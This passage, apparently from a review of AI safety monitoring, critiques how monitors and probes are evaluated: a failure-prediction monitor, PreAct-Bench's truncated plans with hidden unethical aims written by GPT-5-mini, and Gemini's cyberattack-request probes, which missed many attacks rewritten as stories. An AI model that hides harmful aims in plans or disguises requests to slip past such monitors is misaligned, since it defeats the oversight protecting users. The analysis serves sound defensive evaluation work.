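Mahato and Ren then set the threshold so that 5 percent of steps with normal images scored above it. The monitor raised a warning after two steps in a row above the threshold. Each warning lasted three steps and was followed by a pause of five. The monitor still raised 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images, although warnings were active for only 2.6 percent of the time. At three steps per warning, these figures imply that an episode had about 380 steps, which left many chances for a false alarm.

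Some of those warnings may have been justified, because 43 of the 100 episodes with normal images in the main test ended in failure. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same episodes in which they counted the warnings, so the rate on new episodes could be higher.

The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks. The training and test episodes share the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. If no specific error was logged, they recorded the failure as happening at the time limit, so a probe that only tracked elapsed time could do well on those failures.

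### Plans cut before the first overt step

When the mistake is a deliberate act, researchers can cut the record just before it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains pairs of plans that GPT-5-mini wrote for the same task, one ethical and one with a hidden unethical aim. In one plan, a professor collects examples of graded work, introduces a shared marking guide, and sets up a final review of all grades under the professor's control. In the next step, the professor uses that review to raise the grades of chosen students. The monitor is given only the steps before the grades are raised and must judge whether the plan will turn unethical.

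The metric, Prefix Foresight F1, is the F1 score of those judgements when the monitor sees a given percentage of the steps before the overt act. If there are five such steps, the monitor sees two of them at 40 percent and all five at 100 percent.

| Monitor | F1 with all earlier steps | F1 with 40% of them, range over five subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.907 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 | 0.76–0.90 |
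| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 | 0.17–0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | – |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 | 0–0.11 |
| Flagging every plan | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Half the plans are unethical, so a monitor that flags every plan has an F1 of 2/3. Two small models scored almost exactly that, probably because they flagged nearly every plan. The baseline for the probe's F1 of 0.774 is therefore 2/3.

Given only the first 40 percent of a plan's steps, the probe caught at most about 11 percent of the unethical plans in any subject area. This could mean that the early steps contain no usable signal, or that truncated plans scored lower and rarely reached the threshold. An AUROC for the truncated plans could distinguish these explanations, which F1 at one threshold cannot do.

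GPT-5-mini has one of the top scores, but the researchers leave it out when they name the best monitor because it had written the plans. The human average is also among the top scores, but excluding annotators with an F1 below 0.3 raised it.

F1 on balanced data can also favour the wrong monitor. The researchers recalculated precision for a setting in which 8 percent of cases are unethical, based on estimates of how many user requests are malicious. Gemma 3 27B missed 14 percent of the unethical plans, but only 35 percent of its alarms would be real in that setting. GPT-5.4 missed 31 percent and raised no false alarms in the test. Gemma has the higher F1, yet an operator with few reviewers would prefer GPT-5.4.

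The probe in *PreAct-Bench* classifies Llama 3.3 70B's activations as Llama processes a plan that another model wrote. A good score would support using the probe to check another agent's plans, but would not show that Llama's activations predict Llama's own behaviour.

### What Gemini's production probes look for

Google has put activation probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes classify the input, so they are meant to detect harmful requests, not to predict what the model will do. This task is closer to Gao's test on high-stakes inputs than to the AgentDojo test.

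The researchers chose the threshold by weighting the types of error instead of fixing a limit on false alarms. A given rate of false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as the same rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. The probe they selected for further study flagged 0.7 percent of short ordinary requests and 6.7 percent of short harmless security questions. It missed 9 percent of short attack requests and 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns.

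Simpler designs did particularly badly on long prompts, which agents tend to accumulate. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks placed among long stretches of code. The selected probe, which uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, missed 3 percent of them but flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts.

To reduce errors further, the researchers used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. A second check is less disruptive than halting an agent, so an operator can tolerate more false alarms from the probe.

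Only one test set takes the model's behaviour into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories, and an automated judge confirmed that the replies were harmful. The selected probe missed 42 percent of these requests, its worst result on any type of attack. The researchers leave probes on the model's outputs to future work, and they did not study whether a monitor could flag a response partway through. The use of probes in Gemini is therefore evidence that they can screen requests with little compute, but not that they can predict when Gemini will misbehave.
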